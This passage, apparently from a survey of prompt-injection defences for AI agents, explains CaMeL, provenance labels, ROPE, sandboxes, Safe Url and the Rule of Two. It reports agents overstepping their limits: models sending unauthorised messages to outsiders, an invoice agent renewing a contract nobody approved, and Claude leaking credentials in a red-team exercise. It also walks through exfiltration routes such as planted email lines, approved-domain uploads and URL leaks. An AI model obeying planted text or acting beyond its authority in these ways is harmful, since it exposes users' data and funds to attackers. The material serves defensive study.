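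The harness connects the planner and the quarantined model by storing each untrusted result in a variable, a named container. The planner can ask the harness to pass a variable to a tool or to the quarantined model without reading its contents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that the original pattern also lets the planner receive restricted answers, such as a choice from a fixed list. If the quarantined model can only label an email "invoice", "complaint" or "other", an attacker who hijacks it can cause a wrong label but can't pass an instruction to the planner.

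Many tasks need answers that don't fit on a fixed list. Separating the models still protects the plan in these tasks, but an attacker can change the values the plan uses. Suppose the planner uses the quarantined model to extract the report recipient's address from an email, and stores the answer in a variable. A line planted in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the planner would then send the report there without having read the email.

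### How CaMeL turns a request into checked code

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") follows these values through the task. Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in his own pattern. For the Bob task, the planner might write a program like this:

```
email  = find_latest_email(sender="Bob")
name   = quarantined_model("Which report does this ask for?", email)
report = find_file(name)
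send_email(to="Bob", attachment=report)
```

Going by the descriptions from Willison, TechSpot and Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL would handle the task in five steps:

1. The planner writes the program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the name of a report. It has no tools and no memory.
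4. The interpreter gives each value a provenance label, a tag that records where the data came from. The report's name carries a label showing that it came from an email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The program contains one instruction to send an email, and its recipient is Bob. The planted line is meant to trigger a second email to an outside address, but nothing in the program would send one. The attacker can still influence the name that the quarantined model returns, so the policy must cover the case where `report` now holds the salary file.

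Fixing the program in advance also makes CaMeL rigid. Kolluri and colleagues point out that its plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If Bob's email asks for a chart that still has to be made from the sales data, the program has no step for making it.

### The rule for combining and checking labels

CaMeL belongs to a family of designs based on information-flow control, a long-established computer security method. Such a system labels all data, passes the labels on to any data derived from it, and checks them before acting. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, set out the rules formally.

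An integrity label is either T, for trusted, or U, for untrusted. The labels have an order, written T ⊑ U, in which U is the more restrictive. If the system derives a value z from x and y, then z receives the more restrictive of their two labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

A result is trusted only if all of its inputs are trusted, so a summary of ten company documents and one stranger's email is untrusted, even if the email contributed nothing to it. The rule is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used.

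A confidentiality label works similarly. It can list the people allowed to read a piece of data. When the system combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result.

The policy sets the most restrictive label it will accept for each part of a tool call. A call f(a₁, …, aₙ) satisfies the policy only if

ℓ ⊑ π(f), and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument aᵢ

Here ℓ is the label of the context in which the agent decided to make the call, and ℓᵢ is the label of argument aᵢ. The policy sets the limits π(f) on ℓ and πᵢ on ℓᵢ. The context matters because a planner that has read an untrusted email may have chosen the call on an attacker's instructions, even if every argument looks harmless.

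Kolluri and colleagues consider two policies sufficient for most practical purposes. The *trusted action* policy permits a call if the agent chose it in a trusted context and all the arguments that need to be trusted are trusted. The *permitted flow* policy permits a call that sends data out if every recipient may read the data. A tool for sending email can accept a call that satisfies either policy.

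Suppose that Bob may read sales reports but not salaries, and that the trusted action policy covers both the recipient and the attachment. The checks would give these results:

| Proposed call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the sales report to Bob | Fails, because the email chose the file | Passes | Runs |
| Send the salary file to the outside address | Fails, because the email chose the file and the address | Fails, because this address has no right to the file | Does not run |
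| Send the salary file to Bob | Fails, because the email chose the file | Fails, because Bob may not read it | Does not run |
| Send a different sales report to Bob | Fails, because the email chose the file | Passes | Runs |

The outside address cannot be used as a recipient for confidential data. The report name is just as untrusted, but it must be accepted because the user let Bob choose the report. The permitted flow policy makes this safe enough by limiting the choice to files Bob may already read.

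An attacker who controls the email could still pick any of those files, and an intruder in Bob's account would then receive it. The attacker could also mislead the user if the agent reports the email's contents.

These guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. If an administrator had mistakenly marked the salary file as readable by all staff, the system would send it to Bob. If Bob were a new client whom nobody had added to the sales report's list, the system would block the legitimate request or refer it to the user.

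### FIDES and the cost of strict rules

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that relaxes CaMeL's separation. Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, but its planner may open a variable and read the full content. This lets FIDES change its plan after reading an email, for example, but it also makes the planner's context untrusted. From then on, FIDES needs the user's approval for any action that requires a trusted context.

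Costa and colleagues report a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers, put the fall in completed tasks at up to 30%. The two descriptions can both be right, because 30% is the upper end of a range.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that these comparisons are unfair to strict designs. Earlier studies counted a task as failed if it needed even one action outside the policy, then compared the result with an undefended agent that could take any action. In practice, many companies would not give an undefended agent that much freedom. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can read on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask for confirmation before consequential actions.

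With labels, the system needs fewer approvals than an agent that always asks, because it only has to ask about calls that fail the policy. On AgentDojo, a basic version of information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 and completed no fewer tasks.

The team's agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid reading untrusted text too early. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human approvals. These tests counted approvals under benign conditions and assumed a person would grant every request on a successful task, so they measure how often the agent would interrupt people, not how well people would judge the requests.

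### Setting acceptable sources for each argument

A single trusted-or-untrusted label can't express everything the user meant. In the Bob task, the user trusts Bob to choose the report but not its recipient. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each sensitive argument its own rule about acceptable sources.

Before deployment, the operator lists the tools that can change something or send data out, and marks the arguments through which an attacker could cause harm. When a task begins, a model called the router reads the user's request and trusted facts about the account, but no emails or web pages. It chooses a rule for each marked argument. The value might have to come from:

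- the user's request or the user's own identity;
- a source that the user named and whose identity the platform can verify, such as a signed email from a particular sender;
- a protected record of the user's own actions, such as completed transactions.

The router can also fix an argument to one value. As the agent works, ordinary software records the source of each text the agent reads. Before a sensitive call, this software checks that each marked value appears in full in a source that the value's rule accepts. If an argument is a list, every item must pass, so an attacker can't add a recipient to a legitimate email.

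In the Bob task, the router could fix the recipient as Bob and allow the report's name to come from his verified email. Unlike with CaMeL, the agent can read documents and call tools in any order, because ROPE restricts the values the agent uses, not the order of its steps. Rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

ROPE relies on the platform to verify who sent a message. A signature can show that an email came from Bob's account, but not that Bob was using it. If an intruder used the account to ask for the salary file, ROPE's source check would let the file's name through because it appeared in an accepted source. The company would still need to control which files Bob may receive.

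*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks in which the agent uses the right tool with the wrong argument. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, but a planted message elsewhere supplies a different account. The tool and the amount stay the same, so a list of permitted tools would not reveal the attack.

ToolFence has a model turn the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the effect it may have, acceptable sources for its arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses allowed. A deterministic monitor then checks every call against these permissions. It would refuse a payment to a new account or a second payment to the correct one.

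The original permissions may leave out a legitimate step. For example, an agent asked to reply with a file may need to search a shared drive first. A separate model reviews the missing permission and may add it, after which the monitor checks the call again. This makes ToolFence more flexible than a fixed plan, but part of the security then depends on a model's judgement.

### Testing whether outside text caused a tool call

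*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify what caused an agent to propose a tool call. For each proposed call, it reruns the same step with the outside content rewritten to weaken any instructions but keep the facts. The call should appear again if the user's request supports it, and disappear or change if it came from a planted instruction.

AttriGuard's second run uses the same history of earlier steps, so it can't drift onto a different plan. AttriGuard rewrites the outside content at several strengths and treats calls with the same meaning as matches, because models often phrase the same action differently. MELON instead replaces the user's request and keeps the outside content.

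AttriGuard gives no guarantee, because the model reads untrusted text in both runs. He, Zhu and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks based on the methods of Nasr and colleagues. The attackers knew the user's task and the defence, and could observe its responses. On Gemini 2.5, the attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard and 29.5% to 82.0% of the time against other defences that had done well against static attacks.

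The next table gives the main results for four designs. The attack success rates are shares of attacked tasks.

| Design | Model and benchmark | Attack success rate | Effect on legitimate tasks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn | From 49.6% to 0.3% | Completion fell from 46.7% to 36.7% | Not compared here |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max on AgentDojo | From 21.2% to 0% | Completion fell by 2.0 percentage points | 1.63× runtime overhead |
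| AttriGuard | Four models on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench | 0% against static attacks | Completion fell by about 3% | About twice the tokens |
| CaMeL, as tested by He, Zhu and colleagues | The AttriGuard tests | 0% against static attacks | Completion fell by about 20% | About five times the tokens |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differed. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to revise its plan and follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These tasks are hard for strict designs, and GPT-4o-mini completed fewer than half of them even without a defence. Agents using three competing defences, DRIFT, PFI and Progent, completed 18.3%, 15.0% and 6.7% of the tasks, respectively.

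The developers of each new design also ran its tests, and rivals have reported worse results. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) compared ROPE with their own system on seven groups of tasks. Some attacks got past ROPE in three groups, while none got past SPILLWAY. SPILLWAY accepts a recipient if the user named it, or if it came from a structured field, such as an email's sender line, and did not also appear in free text.

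SPILLWAY also cleans incoming text, and one of its rules removes passages in the format that AgentDojo uses for its standard injection, so its perfect score on that injection may partly reflect how well its rules fit the test.

Lim and colleagues say that no check on recipients can prevent an attacker from getting the agent to send false information to a legitimate recipient, or to repeat a planted claim in its answer to the user. In the Bob task, the agent could send the right report to the right person with a misleading message attached.

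### Tasks that require acting on untrusted text

The main objection to these designs is that many real tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Ma and colleagues describe this as a shared-channel problem, because the information a delegated task needs arrives by the same route as the attack. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ClawGuard* that CaMeL is incompatible with open-ended agents, which choose their tool calls as they go.

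Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that existing benchmarks hide this drawback. In these benchmarks, the user's request usually specifies the whole task, so a defence can make the agent ignore instructions in the environment and still score well. Real agents may have to follow a configuration file or choose what to do based on whether a document meets a condition.

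AgentPI, a benchmark released in February 2026, has five types of task that depend on information the agent finds along the way, each with matching attacks. The study tested eight defences, from text filters to monitors that check actions. None combined high trustworthiness, defined as security and explainability, with high utility and low delay. Some monitors cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. Others refused tasks so early that the agent was of little use for complex work. The text filters were cheap but did not reliably stop sophisticated attacks.

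AgentPI supports the objection but doesn't show that the three goals are incompatible. Eight defences are a small sample, and the team stopped collecting papers in October 2025, before ROPE, ToolFence and AttriGuard were published. ROPE's results on AgentDyn suggest that a design can recover some of the lost tasks if it lets the user's request determine which sources count.

None of these designs can help much when the user gives an outsider complete control. If a user says "complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file, the attacker only has to add an item. He, Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases from AttriGuard's goals, but they include tasks with limited delegation. For example, a user may let a web page's language decide whether Alice or Bob receives an email without authorising an email to Carol.

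Many designs also depend on the tools being trustworthy. Ma and colleagues assume that no tools or tool descriptions are malicious, and Kolluri and colleagues trust the way the tools are built. These assumptions exclude some of the attacks that recent models resist least. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on five models, undefended agents resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks in web pages and other retrieved content. On two benchmarks of attacks through MCP servers, they resisted 62.10% and 75.86% on average. They resisted only 56.67% of the attacks hidden in skill files, which add instructions and scripts to an agent.

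Zhao and colleagues developed ClawGuard partly for these cases. It derives rules from the user's request, asks the user to confirm them and checks each tool call. It resisted between 86.67% and 94.21% of attacks on the three tool and skill benchmarks, which is an improvement, although some attacks still succeeded.

### What the Defense Trilemma proves

Two papers from 2026 use mathematics to argue that some failures are unavoidable. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a wrapper that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it. They assign every prompt x a danger score f(x) and define the prompt as safe if f(x) is below a chosen threshold τ.

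A wrapper D turns a prompt x into another prompt D(x). Bhatt and colleagues prove that it cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, so the result is always safe.

The proof assumes that the score changes smoothly, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is in one piece. (It also needs a technical condition that any two different prompts can be separated.)

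In a simple example, prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and every other number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete.

This result concerns a prompt exactly at the threshold, which may be harmless in practice. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that if the danger score rises faster beyond the threshold than the wrapper can reduce it, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

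The argument does not apply to an ordinary filter that isn't continuous. In the example, Bhatt and colleagues note that a filter could leave every number below 0.5 unchanged and replace all the others with 0. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't require continuity. It shows that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly an obstacle, since such a wrapper works by replacing attacks with harmless text.

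The proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real prompts and defences satisfy those assumptions. According to the paper, the theorems don't cover training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists, output filters, human review, or systems that may reject a prompt. The result also doesn't apply to CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE, because they decide which actions may run and don't depend on a wrapper that makes every prompt safe.

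### When an honest request and an attack look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) applies more directly to agents like the one handling Bob's email. It draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the context, including who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what conditions they share it. The same words can therefore be a legitimate request in one situation and an attack in another.

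Suppose an email from Bob's account asks for a copy of the sales report to be sent to his accountant. Bob may have written the request, in which case the user would be happy to agree. Or an intruder in his account may have written the same words and given their own address. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, including the results of all its checks, it must behave the same way in both.

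Let p be the probability that the agent sends the copy. Then p is also the probability that the attack succeeds in the second world, and 1 − p is the probability that the agent blocks a legitimate request in the first. The two always add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these error rates must therefore be 50% or more. If the agent sends the copy 10% of the time, the attack succeeds just as often, but the agent blocks 90% of honest requests. A deterministic rule is always wrong in one of the two worlds.

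The theorem applies only when the agent can't tell a legitimate situation from one that an attacker could really create. It doesn't prove that every deployment has such a pair of situations, and it assumes a standard for deciding which action is appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that these ambiguous situations will become more common as agents work more independently, but the proof doesn't cover that prediction.

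Their experiments show how easily current models accept a false context. They gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a request that authorised it only to read, then had a second copy of the model write emails designed to make it send a reply. This attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The assistant had instructions to act without asking the user first, which probably raised the success rate.

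The most common trick was to invent an earlier message in which the user had given permission. Provenance labels could catch this, because the supposed permission arrived inside an untrusted email. They would not settle the question of Bob's accountant, because the label correctly shows that the request came from Bob's account.

Models can also confuse permissions when nobody is attacking them. In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 email threads that each contained a task the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added an instruction that external communication needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12% of the threads.

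Extra checks can let an agent tell two situations apart, and the theorem then no longer applies to them. The agent could check a signature, compare the accountant's address with company records, or ask the user. Each check works only for some claims. For example, checking a signature would not reveal an intruder in Bob's account, but phoning Bob probably would.

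## Sandboxes, narrow permissions and checks on outgoing data

Once a planted instruction has fooled an agent, the potential damage depends on what the agent can reach and what it can do there. Security engineers call this potential damage the blast radius. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius keeps growing as people give agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but its developers now routinely work with that level of access.

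Teams limit the damage a compromised agent can do with mostly deterministic controls on files, networks, credentials and outgoing data. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, treats these controls as a core defence because detection alone is unreliable. The brief draws on discussions with security experts and lists practices that some developers have adopted. It doesn't report how many companies use each practice or how well each one works.

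### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis, a method from traditional software security, to decide where controls should go. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In the Bob example, the source is Bob's email and the sink is a mail tool that can send files to any address. Defenders trace each path from a source to a sink and try to block it.

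Routes for leaking data can be hard to spot. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email its user without approval. These emails could contain images stored on an outside website. When the user opened one, the mail program requested the images, and those requests could carry private data to the attacker. The emails looked harmless because they never left the user's mailbox.

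### File and network sandboxes

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on a developer's own computer. The sandbox has two boundaries:

- **Files:** the agent can change files in its working folder but not elsewhere.
- **Network:** all internet traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains. If the agent needs a new domain, the proxy asks the user.

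The operating system enforces the file and network boundaries on the agent and any program it starts. Both are needed because a hijacked agent could send out secret keys if there were no network boundary, and without the file boundary it could alter system files, escape from the sandbox and reach the network.

Claude Code used to ask for permission before running most commands. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced these prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about work that stayed inside the sandbox's boundaries. This figure measures interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stops.

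In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the prompt, the model and its classifiers had no obvious reason to flag it. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped this attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

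A sandboxed agent can still damage the files it has permission to edit. The software around the sandbox can also have flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three ways for a downloaded project to run code in Claude Code before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings.

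Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of three products. In the table, a container is an enclosed space for running programs on a server, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| Product | Isolation | What a hijacked agent could damage | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The contents of the container | The agent can't reach files on the user's computer, and its workspace disappears after the session |
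| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder | The user has to judge technical requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shared, and any services the user connected | It takes longer to start, and the company's security software can't see inside |

Anthropic chose the strictest local isolation for Cowork because its users are mostly office workers, who can't be expected to judge a technical command. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so any startup failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Companies can retrieve Cowork's activity logs afterwards, but they can't monitor it live with their usual security software.

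### Credentials and limits inside tools

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach on a computer, while credentials determine what it can do in other systems. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends replacing permanent passwords or keys with short-lived credentials that cover one task and one system. If someone steals such a credential, they get less access, for less time. But stopping the agent doesn't cancel the credentials it already has, so security teams have to revoke those separately.

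An agent may not need to hold the real credential. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. The agent uses a limited credential to send its changes to a proxy, which checks them before attaching the real one. For example, the proxy checks that the agent is changing only the branch (a separate copy of the code) that the user chose. A hijacked agent could still put harmful code in that branch, but it couldn't steal the user's credentials and use them elsewhere.

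Designers can also put limits inside a tool. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds, but whose employer uses software to cap the amount because it expects some customers to lie. An email tool could similarly read messages only from trusted senders and send them only to approved recipients, and a payment tool could pay only known suppliers. Cowork's users can let the agent read a folder, edit it, or edit it without deleting anything.

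An action can fall within these limits without being part of the task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its own work can continue. The supplier and the amount are within the payment tool's limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends combining such limits with task-specific permissions and a separate approval for new commitments.

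Narrow permissions also take up users' time. Someone has to add each new supplier before the agent can pay it, and OpenAI warns that people may turn to less supervised tools if controls obstruct legitimate work. Granting each permission only when a task needs it, then revoking it, would reduce the risk, but the Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research question. This approach is poorly suited to recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from a user's inbox.

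Some developers offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. This protects the user's accounts, but the agent can't do anything that requires signing in. Some also direct users to lists of vetted tools. Vetting can catch malicious tools, but a vetted tool can still retrieve unsafe content. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes its security checks and then loads a project description with planted instructions. A tool that runs on someone else's server can also change after the user has approved it.

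### Separate sessions and stored memory

Starting a new session clears the model's context, including anything planted in the previous session. The user may then have to explain the task or their preferences again.

Notes saved between sessions avoid this inconvenience but can preserve a planted instruction. Anthropic lists saved memories, project instruction files, shared folders and the stored state of scheduled agents as places where an injection could persist, and the agent would then reload it at every start. OpenAI recommends that companies isolate and review stored context so that it can't silently redirect sensitive actions. Anthropic expects developers to increasingly need classifiers that check stored context at the start of a session.

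Developers can also separate contexts within a task, as in the Dual LLM pattern, where one model reads untrusted text and reports to the main agent. Anthropic warns that this may introduce a new risk, because the main agent could trust the reading model's answers more than raw text since they came from another part of the same system. Provenance labels would keep those answers marked as untrusted.

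### Lists of approved destinations

Many sandboxes allow connections only to a list of approved domains. This stops the agent from contacting an unknown server, but it doesn't control what the agent does on an approved one.

Cowork's list of approved domains included Anthropic's API, the service through which software uses Claude, because the product can't work without it. The security firm PromptArmor showed that instructions planted in a user's file could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving every function it offers. The company added a proxy that recognises the session's own credential and rejects requests made with any other.

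Lists can also become outdated. Willison describes how Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received data that an agent sent there.

### How Safe Url checks a link

An agent can leak data by opening a web page, even if it never fills in a form. To load the page, the agent has to send the site the page's full address, and an attacker may have tricked it into including private information in that address. The site can record the address, and the user may not notice because an agent can load a page or image in the background.

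OpenAI's defence, Safe Url, is meant to detect when information from a conversation would reach a third party in this way. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check behind it:

1. A separate program scans the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent wants to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the record.
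3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. The address already existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's private data.
4. If the address isn't there, the system either blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way, or shows the user the information it would send and asks for confirmation.

The system does not need to identify which parts of an address are secret. It also avoids a weakness of approved-site lists, where a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one. But many harmless addresses are missing from the record. OpenAI says that when a website's owner asks for it not to be catalogued, users have to confirm every link to it.

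OpenAI uses Safe Url for navigation in its Atlas browser and for searches and navigation in deep research. OpenAI doesn't claim that the pages themselves are trustworthy, and an agent could still load a public page with planted instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an independent review, notes that small leaks would remain possible even with further restrictions on repeat visits. It adds that Safe Url protects users only if every product team at OpenAI adopts it.

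A similar rule for Claude had a flaw that allowed such a leak. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, and also links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links revealed, according to Willison, the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by preventing Claude from following links on pages it had fetched.

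### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode removes many of ChatGPT's outside connections instead of checking each request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

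In this mode, deterministic restrictions limit ChatGPT to browsing stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests to outside sites. They also disable agent mode and deep research, and prevent ChatGPT from downloading files or retrieving images from the web.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* also lists what the setting leaves unchanged. Users can still upload files, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An instruction planted in an uploaded file or stored web page could still lead to a wrong answer.

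Data could also leak through connected apps. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app actions that conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable actions that change something unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

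Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode.

### Google's layered design for agents in Chrome

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent that works across several sites can get around this separation by reading a page where the user is logged in and typing what it learned into another site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tries to restore the separation for its Gemini agent.

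For each task, the design sorts websites into a read-only set and a read-writable set, where the agent may also click and type. If the agent wants to use another site, a gating function that never receives untrusted web content determines whether the site is relevant to the task. The browser also hides parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as embedded advertisements.

Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a supermarket. The agent only needs to read the recipe site, but it has to be able to write to the supermarket's site. A comment planted under the recipe might make the agent order the wrong food, but it shouldn't be able to make it open the user's bank account. The first version was simpler and tracked only the sites the agent could both read and write to.

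A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action after the agent has planned it. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action and, like some output classifiers, no unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and sends the agent the reason. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

Chrome also has a deterministic check that limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, much like Safe Url. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injections.

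If the agent handled Bob's request through a webmail site, it would need write access to that site, and the site limits would then let it email anyone. The critic might reject the outside address but, like an output classifier, couldn't identify which report Bob wanted.

Google acknowledges that the design may cause unnecessary friction and plans to adjust it. It tests the defences with automated attacks, but Parker doesn't say how often the attacks succeed. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of the boundaries.

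### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three capabilities that allows an attacker to steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally.

He argues that people who mix tools from different makers can stay safe only by avoiding this combination, because no single maker controls the result.

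Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in the same session shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability, so the rule also covers unwanted payments and deleted files.

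The agent in the Bob example has all three capabilities. Removing any one of them would block the theft of the salary file, but would also change what the assistant could do:

| Capability removed | How the task would work | What the assistant could no longer do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The user reads Bob's email and tells the agent which report to send | Work out what Bob wants | A company file might itself contain planted text |
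| Private data | The agent sees Bob's email but no company files or other messages | Find and attach the report | The agent could send Bob a misleading reply |
| External communication | The agent prepares a draft and the user sends it | Finish the task alone | The user might overlook an extra file or recipient |

Meta also suggests less drastic versions. The agent could read only messages from trusted senders, but this would fail if an intruder had taken over Bob's account. Or it could send messages only to approved recipients, which would block the outside address but might still let the salary file go to Bob.

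Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session if the change blocks the attack. For example, an agent could search the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This wouldn't work for Bob's request, because the agent has to send the report after opening the company's files.

### Agents that need all three capabilities

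Many useful agents, however, need all three capabilities. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from outsiders, look up private information and send replies. Meta concedes that its rule fits some sought-after uses poorly, such as background tasks in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies have to weigh the security benefit of a narrower agent against its lost usefulness.

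One reply is that some jobs don't need full use of all three capabilities. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts. In another of its examples, a travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, but needs the user's confirmation before it books or pays for anything. This assistant still uses all three capabilities, but a person must approve its use of the third. How much safety that adds depends on whether the person notices a bad request.

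Willison suggests restricting an agent's ability to send data out, which he considers the easiest capability to limit without making the agent much less useful. This can work well for research or analysis, where the agent mainly has to report back to its user. It is harder for an email assistant, which has to send information to other people. Provenance labels offer finer control in such cases.

More optimistically, models and classifiers may become good enough to make it safe to combine all three capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should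 have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Even if the 720 attempts were a random sample of real attacks, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second package, which steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could recognise this, and still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A network sandbox could stop the second package from sending the data to an unapproved server, even if auto mode had let it run.

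## Choosing which agent actions need human approval

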